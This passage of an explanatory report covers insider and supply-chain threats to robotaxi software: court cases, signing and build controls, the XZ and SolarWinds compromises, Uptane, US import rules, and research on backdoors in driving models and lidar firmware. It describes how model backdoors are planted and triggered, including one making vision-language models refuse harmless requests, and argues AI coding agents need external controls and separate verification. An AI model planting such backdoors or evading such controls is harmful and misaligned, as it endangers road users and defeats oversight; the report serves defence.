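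The undisputed facts in *Tesla, Inc. v. Tripp* (U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, 2020) are narrower. Tripp ran queries on the manufacturing system, took photographs in the factory and gave information to a reporter. Judge Miranda Du called the sabotage allegation hyperbole at most, and the allegation about code changes "perhaps not precisely true". She still found the gist of Musk's email true and rejected Tripp's defamation claim.

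Tripp also argued that he couldn't have broken Nevada's computer crime law because his job gave him access to the data. Du refused to dismiss the claim on that ground because the law covers unauthorised use as well as unauthorised access. The case settled before trial. Tripp agreed to pay Tesla $400,000 and did not contest its trade-secret and computer-crime claims (Chiem, 2020, *Ex-Worker To Pay $400K To End Tesla 'Saboteur' Feud*). The case is good evidence that someone with legitimate access leaked data, but the court made no finding that Tripp altered a vehicle or its software.

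In the 2020 case, Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian national, travelled to Nevada several times that August and tried to bribe an employee of a large company to install malware on its network. The employee reported him, the company called the FBI, and Kriuchkov later pleaded guilty to conspiracy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. Court papers didn't name the company, but Elon Musk confirmed that it was Tesla.

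A Russian national offered a Tesla employee a bribe to help introduce malware into the company's network, planning to steal data and demand a ransom for it. Tesla's main protection was the employee's decision to report the offer, and the judge acknowledged that the network had not been compromised. Prosecutors alleged a bribe of $1 million in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*, but the judge put the offer at $500,000 at sentencing. SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* reports a sentence of ten months, roughly the time he had already spent in custody, and about $14,825 in restitution.

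More recent cases involving carmakers also concern information. Prosecutors have charged two former Volkswagen engineers, alleging that they made more than $300,000 by trading on confidential plans with the electric carmaker Rivian, according to Law360's *Volkswagen Engineers Charged With Rivian Deal Inside Trades*. Tesla accused a robotics startup of taking trade secrets about robotic hands, but a court denied Tesla an injunction because it hadn't shown it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Denied Injunction in Robotics Startup Trade Secrets Suit* (2025).

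None of these cases shows an insider changing how a car drives. The Austin case comes closest, but there the cars wouldn't start. The lack of such a case is only mildly reassuring, because a company may mistake deliberate interference for a fault, as the Austin dealership did, and it may not disclose what it finds. Lu's conviction also shows that a developer with a grievance will sometimes sabotage an employer's software, and vehicle companies employ many developers.

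### Review, separated duties, expiring access and logs

Under two-person review, a change takes effect only after someone other than its author has approved it. Companies commonly apply this to source code, but build settings, signing requests and fleet-wide commands need it just as much. It works against malicious, bribed and impersonated employees if the reviewer is honest and examines the change properly.

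Two-person approval fails when one person can use two accounts, and insiders do borrow accounts. Maxwell Schultz, a former contractor, used another employee's account to hide his intrusion into his old employer's network. He caused more than $860,000 in losses and received two years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former contractor sent to federal prison for hacking employer's network*. Each approval should therefore require something that a colleague can't easily borrow, such as a physical token and a fingerprint.

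Separation of duties means giving the steps of a sensitive process to different people. The engineer who writes the braking change shouldn't also run the build server, and whoever runs the build server shouldn't hold a signing key. Duties should also be separated among the people who enforce these rules. The U.S. Department of Justice describes an IT worker named Stafford whose duties included disabling the accounts of departing staff. On the evening after his dismissal, he tried about ten times to get into the network with his credentials and those of a former co-worker. They failed, but he later went to prison for damaging the company's computers.

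Investigations need the same separation. Nickolas Sharp stole gigabytes of data from his employer, a technology company, and was purportedly helping to repair the breach he had caused. He received six years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*. If a bad release reaches a fleet, the people who built and signed it will know the most about it, but they shouldn't be the only ones to investigate it.

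Short-lived permissions expire when a task is finished. If a build engineer needs access to the release server for two hours a week, a two-hour permission means that someone who steals the engineer's credentials can use that access for only 2 of the week's 168 hours. It does less to stop the engineer, who can misuse those two hours or invent a reason to ask for more. Expiry also doesn't remove code already planted, and in Lu's case, cutting off his access triggered the damage. When a developer leaves on bad terms, the company should therefore review that person's recent changes as well as disable the account.

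A tamper-evident log makes later editing detectable. For each new entry eₙ, the logging system computes a digest that also covers the previous digest:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here H is a hash function, which is also used to produce the digest in code signing. Altering or removing an old entry changes every later digest. If a separate team or an outside company keeps copies of recent digests, the mismatch is obvious. An insider can still destroy the log, but whoever holds the copies will notice.

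In a case described by the U.S. Secret Service (2023), a bank fired an engineer in March 2020. According to the indictment, he then used his company laptop to delete code repositories, ran a script to delete logs, and opened sessions in other employees' names. A tamper-evident log would have exposed the deletions, but it would still have recorded the wrong names for those sessions, because a log identifies the account and not the person using it. Logs are still useful for investigation. Tesla's audit logs pointed to Tripp, and police used an internet address in the Austin server's log to find their suspect.

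Falco and Siegel propose extending such records into the car. Each module would regularly compute a digest of its own software, store it on several other modules and report it to the manufacturer through a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to rewrite. This would expose a technician who swaps in an old module or installs an unapproved software version. It is weaker against an attacker with arbitrary access, who can replace a module's code with code that still reports the original digest.

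### Splitting the signing key

In threshold signing, a company divides the power to sign among several people. For example, it can split a private key into five shares so that any three holders can produce a signature together but two can't. Nobody has to assemble the whole key, and the car still checks the signature with a single public key.

Suppose that an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each of the five holders in a given year, and that these events are independent. If one holder's approval is enough, the attacker needs to compromise only one of them:

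1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049, or about 4.9%.

If a signature needs three holders, the attacker must compromise at least three:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001, or about 0.001%.

The risk falls by a factor of about 5,000. Requiring all five holders would reduce it further but make urgent updates harder to release. If each holder is unreachable 10% of the time, all five are reachable only 59% of the time, while at least three are reachable 99% of the time.

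The figure of 0.001% depends heavily on the holders being compromised independently of one another. If all five use the same model of laptop, and there is a 0.1% chance that a single flaw lets an attacker into all of them, the total risk is about 0.1%. That is a hundred times the calculated figure, even though no individual holder has become noticeably less reliable.

Tampering before the release reaches the holders undermines the calculation even more. The holders typically see a digest and a report that the tests passed, and neither would reveal a change made on the build server, so all five would approve the malicious build in good faith. The table adds a 1% chance of such a build to the same example.

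| Situation | One approval needed | Three approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker can only compromise key holders | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| Attacker also has a 1% chance of tampering with the build | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Build is already malicious and all five approve it | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, three approvals reduce the risk by a factor of about six instead of 5,000, and in the third they make no difference. More key holders wouldn't help, because they would all be approving the same file based on the same evidence. The company would gain more by having some key holders compile the reviewed source independently and refuse to sign unless their result matches the release.

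AI coding agents, programs that write and change software with little supervision, can hold many of the same permissions as developers and build engineers. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues that companies should treat AI models as insider risks, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, even without malice. He wants the controls on a model's access and actions to sit outside the model, and an authorised person to be able to stop it mid-task. He also says no model should verify its own work, or control both a system's behaviour and the evidence used to judge it. Under these rules, an agent at a robotaxi company could propose a change to the braking code, but couldn't approve it, sign it or edit the log. Nadella supports using models to test one another,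 but warns that this can leave one opaque system monitoring another. His essay doesn't test these principles, but the threshold arithmetic supports his point about verification. Five copies of one model are likely to miss the same malicious change, so their five approvals may be worth little more than one.

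## Tampering with code before it reaches the vehicle

In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker, who may never have worked for the company, tampers with code, tools, models or parts before they reach the vehicle. If the attacker alters a release before it reaches the people who sign it, five honest key holders can sign malicious code. Attackers can also poison learned models or alter sensors this way, but attacks on ordinary code are better documented.

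*Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025) lists the places a robotaxi company's code comes from: open-source libraries, commercial modules such as maps, the company's own code, its build and test systems, and its update servers. The paper cites a catalogue of 107 ways to attack software supply chains in general, which the catalogue links to 94 real incidents.

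### A library with a patient new maintainer

Open-source libraries are free code that volunteers often maintain. An attacker can publish a malicious library under a name that resembles a popular one and wait for a developer to mistype the name. Haque and colleagues cite a study that found 4,669 malicious package files in the main public collection for Python, a language that autonomy developers use for tools and machine learning. An attacker can also take over a library that companies already trust, and their build systems will download the attacker's version as a routine update.

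XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems include, is the best-known example of an attacker taking over an open-source project. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), an unidentified contributor called Jia Tan began sending harmless improvements in October 2021. Lasse Collin, who maintained the library unpaid, had mentioned his health problems on its mailing list. Several accounts, probably fake, pressed him to hand over control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

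In February 2024, Jia Tan hid malicious code in files that looked like test data, then published a release archive with an altered build script. The script added the hidden code to the library during compilation. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads this library, so the attacker could have run commands on those machines without logging in.

Anyone who reviewed the public repository would have missed the script, because it was only in the release archive. Such archives routinely contain extra generated files, so the script looked normal there. The signature was also genuine. Collin confirmed in a notice reproduced by Openwall (2024) that Jia Tan had created and signed the malicious archives.

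Andres Freund, a software engineer, exposed the backdoor five weeks after the release. He had noticed that remote logins were using too much processing time, according to his disclosure, quoted in Walton's *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma* (2024). By the time he exposed it, the library was in test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used Linux systems. Debian stopped its builds and reinstalled its build machines in case the library had compromised them.

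The attack left plenty of evidence, including years of emails and a public record of every code change. But people found the backdoor only because it was slow and an outsider could measure the delay, and few outsiders can measure anything on a robotaxi's main computer.

### Components that arrive without source code

Suppliers often deliver ECU firmware as a compiled program without the source code. An attacker in the supplier's network can alter the program before delivery, and the carmaker will accept it if it has the supplier's signature and passes the acceptance tests. The carmaker can't check the program against its source code, and most of the evidence of tampering stays on the supplier's machines.

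The deployment guide for Uptane, a framework for securing vehicle updates, suggests confirming each delivery through a second channel. For example, a known contact at the supplier could read out the file's digest on a video call. This would expose a file that someone swapped in transit, but not a build compromised at the supplier, because the contact would then read out the malicious file's digest.

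### The build server

SolarWinds makes Orion, a network management product that much of the US government used. Attackers put a program on SolarWinds' build server that waited for a build of Orion to start. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes how this program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, let the build finish, and then restored the original. It made the swap only if the original matched a known version, because a mismatch could have broken the build and led developers to investigate.

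In October 2019, SolarWinds unknowingly sent customers an update containing attackers' test code, according to Krebs on Security (2021). By February 2020, the attackers were inserting a backdoor into updates, which SolarWinds signed and distributed through its normal process. The attack did not become public until December 2020.

Developers who looked at the source before or after a build saw nothing wrong, and the signing process received the file from the usual server. Investigators later found the attackers' program and its encrypted log on that server. The mismatch between the shipped product and its source was also evidence of tampering, but customers couldn't compare the two because Orion's source wasn't public.

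Reproducible builds make the comparison practical. Compiling the same source twice usually gives slightly different files, because the tools record details such as the time and the folder name. Engineers can remove these differences so that the same source, tools and settings always give an identical file. Let s be the reviewed source, B₁ and B₂ two build machines with different administrators, and H the hash function used in code signing. The company releases the software only if

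H(B₁(s)) = H(B₂(s)).

The check fails if an attacker swaps a source file on only one machine, because the two builds' digests then differ, but it passes if both machines use the same malicious library. Rebuilding XZ from its release archive would therefore have reproduced the backdoor, whereas building from the repository would have left out the script that activated it.

### The compiler

Two build machines also agree if both use the same malicious compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading source code can't rule this out. A compiler is itself a program, and developers normally use the existing version to compile the next one. The attack has three stages:

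1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles a chosen program. Thompson chose the Unix login program, but a carmaker's braking code would do.
2. The attacker makes the compiler recognise its own source code and add both changes to any new compiler it produces.
3. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the clean source.

From then on, every compiler built from the clean source is infected, because an infected compiler built it.

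David A. Wheeler developed an answer called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler of different origin. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source, and T the second compiler. The tester computes

C₁ = T(s) and C₂ = C₁(s),

and compares C₂ with A(s), the result of compiling the same source with the suspect compiler. C₁ itself won't match A, because T translates source code differently. But if A is honest, C₁ and A both do what s specifies, so they must produce identical files from the same input. If A is infected, A(s) contains the hidden code and C₂ doesn't.

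T can be slow or outdated, and can even have a backdoor, as long as the backdoor doesn't affect this compilation. The compilers must also give the same output every time. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so someone still has to check that the source is harmless. Carmakers often buy compilers without the source code, so only the vendor can run the test in those cases.

The SolarWinds attackers succeeded with a simpler method, swapping one file. A company that has its compiler's source can run Wheeler's test before installing the compiler on both build machines, but protecting those machines comes first.

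### Signing and update servers

After the build, an attacker can replace the finished file before anyone signs or publishes it. *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a hacker who used a developer's account to replace a cloud company's release files with a program that stole secrets. Researchers dated the account's compromise to March, though the report appeared in October. Comparing the published files with the build server's output would have exposed the swap.

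That comparison may not help if the attacker controls the release process. The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes attackers who abused a software project's own release workflows, the automated scripts that publish new versions.

Update servers are the last stage before software reaches the vehicle. An attacker who controls them can change which file a customer's machine downloads. If the machine checks signatures properly, the attacker needs a signing key to install new code, but can withhold a security fix or offer an old release without one. Zorz (2026) reports in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* that in November 2026 an attacker used the update system of cPGuard, a security product for web hosting, to send a malicious update to nearly 3,000 servers.

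An attack on AOMEI, which makes Windows backup software, shows that an update server may keep little evidence of tampering. Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly changed the company's update settings so that customers' computers downloaded malware. Each change lasted only 5 to 10 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026). Anyone who inspected the server at another time would have found the correct settings.

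The security firm ManageEngine noticed suspicious activity at two customers and warned AOMEI in June. AOMEI at first blamed someone intercepting its updates in transit, and the attackers struck at least twice more. By 20 October, AOMEI still hadn't identified the infected customers, according to Martin and Greig (2026), in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*. A robotaxi operator could identify affected cars by logging every file its servers send and comparing the log with each car's installation record.

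### What researchers have found in vehicle software

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components and their versions. A company can compare it with databases of known flaws. Haque and colleagues did this for three open-source driving systems: Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu; openpilot, which assists a human driver; and Autoware Core.

| System | Known flaws found through the SBOM |
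|---|---|
| Apollo | 84 of 1,532 components affected, 10 of them critically |
| openpilot | 3 flaws, none critical |
| Autoware Core | None |

These figures are a rough guide at best. A second scanner also reported no vulnerable dependencies in Autoware Core, but it had found no dependencies there to scan, so the clean result may reflect what the tools could read. The critical flaws the review names in Apollo are in JavaScript packages, which developers mostly use for web pages and tools, so they may have little to do with driving. The second scanner also separated flaws in code that Apollo uses from flaws in code that it only includes.

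All these flaws appear to be accidental. An SBOM scan is poor at finding deliberate ones, because a new backdoor isn't yet in any vulnerability database. On its release day, the malicious version of XZ would have appeared in an inventory as an up-to-date library with no known flaws. After Freund exposed it, an operator could have used the same inventory to identify which cars to fix.

*Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (Haque et al., 2024) says that numerous supply-chain attacks on firmware have come to light since the 2000s, but it reports no actual supply-chain attack on a vehicle. Its example is a vulnerability in a Hyundai update mechanism that could have let someone tamper with firmware. Vehicle software depends on the kinds of libraries and build tools that attackers have compromised elsewhere, but it is unknown whether anyone has used them to alter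 a vehicle's driving. Companies such as Waymo and Tesla keep their driving software closed, so outsiders can't look for tampering.

### Following one malicious change to the car

Suppose a robotaxi's planning software starts braking when a pedestrian is one stopping distance plus 5 metres away. The reviewed code calculates stopping distance using a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared on a dry road and 5 on a wet one. At 15 metres per second on a wet road, the car therefore starts braking 15²/(2 × 5) + 5 = 27.5 metres from the pedestrian.

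An attacker with access to the build server changes one number during the build, so that the software always uses the dry-road braking figure of 8 metres per second squared. The car now starts braking at 15²/(2 × 8) + 5 = 19.1 metres. On a dry test track it still stops 5 metres short of the dummy. On a wet road, where it can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it hits the pedestrian at nearly 6 metres per second, or 13 mph.

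The colleague who reviewed the source code saw the correct number. The dry-track tests passed, so the key holders sign the software. Every car then accepts the altered software, both on installation and at each start, because the signature is valid. A software bill of materials (SBOM) wouldn't help, because the attacker added no component. A wet-track test of the final build might reveal the problem.

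Signed provenance, a record of how software was made, might catch the change. In the in-toto framework, the company writes a policy called a layout, which lists each step, who may perform it and how its output feeds the next. Whoever performs a step signs an attestation, a statement that includes digests of the files involved. A verifier rejects the release if, for example, the build used a different file from the one reviewers approved. But a compromised build server can sign a false attestation that lists the approved file.

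SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard it is to forge the record of how a piece of software was built. At build level 1 the record only has to exist, at level 2 a hosted build service signs it, and at level 3 the service also keeps its signing key out of reach of the build scripts. Even at level 3, the record is trustworthy only if nobody has compromised the service itself.

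An independent rebuild would have caught this change, because a second machine compiling the reviewed source would have produced a different digest. A layout that requires two matching builds would then have blocked the release. The table shows where each defence would work if the attacker made the change at another point.

| Where the attacker makes the change | SBOM | Signed provenance | Independent rebuild | Signature check in the car |
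|---|---|---|---|---|
| A library's public source | Only after someone reports it | No | No | No |
| A library's release archive | Only after someone reports it | If the policy requires building from the repository | If it starts from the repository | No |
| Source files on the build server | No | If a second machine also attests | Yes | No |
| The compiler | No | If it isn't the approved compiler | If it uses a clean compiler | No |
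| The finished file, before signing | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The finished file, after signing | No | If someone checks it on delivery | No | Yes |

No defence in the table reliably catches a malicious change in a library's public source before someone reports it. Somebody has to read the code or notice odd behaviour, as Freund did. Using fewer libraries also helps. A proposal to stop a Linux component from loading XZ was already under way in February 2024, and that change would apparently have defeated the attack.

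Checking full provenance records is too much work for many ECUs. *Securing Automotive Software Supply Chains* (Moore, Yelgundhalli and Cappos, 2024) proposes Scudo, a system in which three servers each check the full record and the car checks only their signed summaries. On Toradex embedded computers, this added 0.21 seconds to an update. Scudo needs at least one of the three servers to be uncompromised. It also needs a good layout, because even three uncompromised servers would accept a false attestation if the layout required only one build.

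### Stealing Uptane's keys

Uptane is designed to limit what an attacker can do after the build with a stolen key or a captured update server. The Uptane standard explicitly excludes compromised build systems and malware inside a trusted package from its scope, so Uptane would have delivered the altered braking code.

Uptane splits the update service in two. The Image repository holds all the approved software, and people sign its contents with keys that they keep offline. The Director repository specifies which version each car should install, so an automated process signs its instructions with online keys. An ECU that makes the full check installs only software listed in signed data from both repositories.

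Each repository has four signing roles. Root signs the list of valid keys for each role. Targets signs the digests and sizes of the software files. Snapshot signs a list of the versions the repository released together, and Timestamp frequently signs a statement of whether anything is new.

| What the attacker steals | What the attacker gains | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The Director's online keys | Can withhold updates or send genuine versions that don't work together | Approval from the Image repository for any new code |
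| The Image repository's Timestamp and Snapshot keys | Can help to hide new releases or mix versions | A Targets signature for malicious code |
| One supplier's key | Can sign malicious code for that supplier's ECUs | Publication by the Image repository and selection by the Director |
| The Image repository's Targets keys | Can sign malicious code for any ECU | Publication by the Image repository and selection by the Director |
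| One repository's Root keys | Can replace all that repository's other keys | Agreement from the other repository |

An attacker with the keys to Uptane's Director repository can reinstall a version with a known flaw unless the company numbers its releases so that ECUs can refuse older ones. Some ECUs are too weak for the full check, so they examine only the Director's signature and rely on a stronger ECU to do the rest. An attacker who has compromised both the Director and that stronger ECU could send them malicious code. Once the Image repository has published a malicious file, the Director may select it automatically. Uptane's guide treats a compromise of the Image repository as more serious than a compromise of the Director.

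For that reason, the guide recommends threshold signing for the most powerful roles, with at least five of eight keys for Root and, for example, three of four for the Image repository's Targets role. Extra online keys would add no protection, because an attacker who breaks into the server gets them all. After a break-in at either repository, the guide advises updating the affected vehicles by hand. That would be slow for privately owned cars but easier for robotaxis, which return to a depot.

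Researchers have found weaknesses in Uptane itself. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 analysis that used automated reasoning tools to rediscover all five known vulnerabilities and find six new ones, which Uptane's standards body acknowledged. In another study, researchers attacked a working implementation and found that leaving out checks such as expiry dates made some attacks feasible, including holding a car on an old software version. Hagen and colleagues verified key security properties of a different update framework, UniSUF, against an attacker who controls the network. Their proof concerns delivery, so UniSUF too would allow a malicious program that the supplier had approved.

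Uptane is voluntary, but many countries regulate updates by law. UN Regulation 156 covers vehicle approval with regard to software updates and the systems that manage them, according to slides from Uptane. It requires manufacturers to protect updates from manipulation and keep track of the software on their vehicles. Manufacturers can largely choose their own technical methods, so they can comply without independent rebuilds. Like Regulation 155, it doesn't apply in the United States.

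### When the supplier is the suspect

A supplier that writes, builds, signs and updates its own software could send a malicious update with an accurate provenance record. The US government has responded to this possibility by excluding some suppliers. On 14 January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on vehicles and components linked to China or Russia. BIS argues in *Connected Vehicles* that either country could force its companies to hand over data or provide remote access to American cars.

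The rule covers automated driving software, and the hardware and software that let a car communicate with the outside world. It applies to passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds, which includes ordinary robotaxis but not heavy self-driving trucks. According to BIS, vehicles already on the road are exempt. The restrictions arrive in stages:

- From model year 2027, companies can't import or sell cars containing the covered software if it comes from suppliers with a sufficient link to China or Russia.
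- Also from model year 2027, carmakers with such a link can't sell new connected cars in the United States.
- From model year 2030, the ban extends to communications hardware. For parts without a model year, it starts on 1 January 2029.

Companies have had to comply with the BIS rule since 17 March 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). Importers and manufacturers file Declarations of Conformity stating that they have investigated their supply chains. *Import ban on connected vehicles narrowed with general authorizations* explains that BIS has since narrowed the rule with three general authorizations, which let importers carry out certain activities without applying for individual permission.

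China's government accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to discriminate against Chinese companies. Carmakers mostly wanted more time to replace their suppliers. The final rule allowed some leniency on timing and left commercial vehicles to a separate rule, according to *BIS makes flurry of changes to Chinese, Russian connected vehicle ban* (Fortnam, 2025).

The rule is also open to objection on security grounds, because a supplier's nationality is a poor guide to whether its code is safe. SolarWinds was an American company with an American product, so its software would have been allowed under a rule of this kind. The rule also exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it for its own product without sharing the changes, so it wouldn't have stopped XZ either. BIS has a reasonable answer for suppliers that a government can order to act, because no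 technical check can show that a supplier will refuse in five years' time. Carmakers still need independent rebuilds and separate signing keys to protect against an outsider who breaks into an approved supplier.

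## Backdoors in driving models and sensors

Code review and independent rebuilds can expose tampering with ordinary code, but they don't show how a driving model's learned weights will make it behave. The weights can therefore contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a chosen condition (the trigger) occurs.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Let f be an honest model, g the backdoored version, x an ordinary scene and x* the same scene with the trigger added. The attacker wants

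g(x) ≈ f(x), but g(x*) = the attacker's chosen output.

Ordinary tests check only how the model handles scenes like x. Suppose the trigger turns up by chance in one scene in a million, and the company tests the model on 100,000 scenes. The probability that the test includes the trigger at all is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%.

If the trigger appears once during testing, the failure lowers the score by a thousandth of a percentage point, and engineers will probably mistake it for an ordinary error. On the road, the attacker can produce the trigger at will.

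### Tampering with data, weights or architecture

An attacker who poisons training data doesn't need access to the company's computers, because the company itself trains the backdoor into the model. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, assume the attacker works for an outside firm that labels driving data. Such firms are common in the industry. This attacker can change the training examples but knows nothing about the training method.

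To tamper with a pretrained model, an attacker must control the model file or the original training. Developers often download a model that someone else trained and then fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own data. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, altered the weights of finished image classifiers and masked the changes with random noise. On a standard set of small images, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the model. Normal accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so a company that knew the original model's accuracy might notice the larger losses.

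An attacker can also change the architecture, the code that specifies how a model combines its weights and inputs. This requires access to the model's definition file, but not to its training data or learned weights. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, did this to general-purpose models that process images and text. Their added code looks for a trigger in the text and shifts the model's internal representation h by a fixed amount s:

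h′ = h + T·s, where T is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't.

The model computes exactly what it did before unless the trigger is present, so its test scores don't change. Two models refused harmless requests at least 98.7% of the time when the trigger was present.

Code review can find this kind of backdoor in principle, but 14 machine-learning practitioners mostly missed it in a study by Briglia and colleagues. The participants compared clean and altered definition files for two models, and none raised a security concern. For one model, ten preferred the altered version. After the researchers warned them that a backdoor might be present, one person found it in one of the two models. The group was small and had only 20 minutes in total, but a real reviewer would also have to work out which files to read.

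### Experiments on driving models

Some driving systems use a world model to predict how the scene will develop, then plan a path from that prediction. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) edited training clips so that an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet appeared in the first four frames and was missing from the next four. The world model learned to predict that such a rider would vanish, and the planning model, whose training data was clean, chose a path as if the road were clear.

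Other systems use vision-language models, which answer questions about camera images in text. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses faint reflections as the trigger and trains models to put long, irrelevant text before the correct answer, in order to delay the answer without changing it. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines graffiti on walls with a switch of the question's language, for example from English to Chinese. Together these make the model insert text the attacker chose.

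Chen and colleagues used the movements of other vehicles as the trigger. When two cars passed at the same time, for example, the driving model turned sharply left.

| Study | Poisoned share of training data | Success with the trigger | Normal performance | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuai and colleagues | 5% | 86.2% (rider erased and unsafe path chosen) | Slightly better than the clean model | Recorded video |
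| Liu and colleagues | 10% | 0% to 46%, depending on the model, reflection and added text | Quality scores steady for one model, erratic for the other | Recorded images |
| Wang and colleagues | 10% | 100% for both model sizes | Better on some text measures, worse on others | Recorded images |
| Chen and colleagues | 10% | 56% to 100% of trips failed (left turn) | Unaffected on easy routes, somewhat worse on hard ones | Closed-loop simulation |

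In a closed-loop test, the model's commands move the car and so change what it senses next. Only Chen and colleagues ran one, and their simulator gave the model processed information about its surroundings instead of raw sensor data. The other three studies used fixed recordings, so their models could not cause or avoid a collision. None of the four used a real vehicle. *FIGhost* (2025) came closer by testing a traffic-sign backdoor on a closed road, using fluorescent ink and an ultraviolet lamp. But it tested only the recognition component, and the attack may fail if the lamp is more than 20 metres from the sign.

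The world-model result is worrying because poisoning only 2.5% of the training clips made the attack succeed 70% of the time, whereas a clean model made the same pair of errors in 12.5% of cases. But the backdoor wasn't very precise, and also responded to a rider in blue clothes 24.6% of the time and to a yellow bicycle 31.4% of the time. A company might therefore expose the backdoor without guessing the trigger by adding ordinary cyclists to its test clips and checking whether they vanish from the predictions. The size of the experiment is unclear. The paper lists 28 triggered validation clips for the 5% setting, but reports that the world model erased the rider in 92.5% of cases, which isn't a whole number of clips.

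The reflection attack was much weaker. With 5% of the images poisoned, it worked less than 3% of the time in the combinations that Liu and colleagues tested, and it reached a 71% success rate only with 20% poisoned. In one case, the reflection lengthened the average answer from 177 words to 229. The extra words would delay braking only if the car waited for the full answer first. A car that waited for 177 words would probably brake too late even without the attack, since the robotaxi in the earlier example has less than 1.2 seconds to spare.

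Most of the graffiti attack's success came from the language switch. Wang and colleagues found that graffiti alone worked in 30% of cases on the smaller model and 12% on the larger one, averaged over three levels of poisoning. The language switch alone worked in 85% and 95%. An attacker who can paint a wall but can't choose the language of the question would therefore usually fail. Every success rate in the paper's main results is a multiple of 5%, which suggests each may rest on as few as 20 test cases.

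The two-car trigger looks more practical, because an attacker can drive past a robotaxi without touching it. At first, the backdoor was so easy to set off that a single passing car could do it by accident. Chen and colleagues then added training examples in which movements similar to the trigger led to normal driving. On easy routes, this reduced failures caused by these movements from 100% to zero. The extra training also makes the backdoor harder for testers to find by chance.

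### Malware inside a lidar sensor

An uncompromised driving model can still act on false data from a compromised sensor. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2026) tested this with malware inside a lidar unit on a tactical autonomous vehicle. The vehicle ran an unmodified production autonomy stack (its full set of driving software), and its cameras and main computer were uncompromised.

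The attacker had to alter the lidar's firmware beforehand. The study shows what could happen if someone, such as a dishonest firmware supplier, got malware into products from the manufacturer, Ouster. It doesn't show that an outsider could do this, because Ouster engineers helped the researchers build the altered firmware in a closed test environment.

The malware stayed inactive until the sensor received a coded light signal from a handheld device. This took about 0.4 seconds and didn't require precise aim. In separate trials, it worked from 300 feet away and on a sensor passing at about 35 mph. On the autonomous vehicle, the researchers sent the signal from about 100 feet and demonstrated three effects, once each:

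- The lidar stopped sending data, and the vehicle made an emergency stop.
- The lidar reported people who weren't there. The vehicle tried to avoid them and eventually abandoned its mission.
- The lidar left out a traffic barrel in the vehicle's path, and the vehicle hit it.

Filters that look for laser interference are poorly suited to detecting this attack, because the light signal only activates the malware and doesn't create the false points. The malware edits the data inside the sensor, after the normal signal processing, and sends it out with the usual format and timing. It can also make false objects look realistic. In one scene, the point density on a fake pedestrian was within 5% of that on real ones. Removing an object is even harder for a filter to detect, because the result looks like open road.

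Sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors, didn't prevent the collision either. The vehicle drove into the barrel even though its cameras had an unaltered view of it. Hallyburton and Pajic think the software relied mainly on lidar to locate nearby obstacles, though they didn't examine its internal calculations. A different fusion rule might have stopped the vehicle. But with only two kinds of sensor, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, and braking at every disagreement would cause many unnecessary stops.

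Outdoor light occasionally activated the malware by accident, and the signal didn't pass through a commercial building's window. The researchers didn't measure how well any specific defence would have worked.

### What each defence assumes about the attacker

Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from and who changed it. If a car computes a digest of each clip as it records it, the company can detect edits made after the recording, such as an inserted delivery rider. Provenance doesn't stop a dishonest annotator, because the record shows who supplied a label but not whether the label is correct. Having an independent firm relabel a sample of the clips would help, unless the attacker has compromised that firm too.

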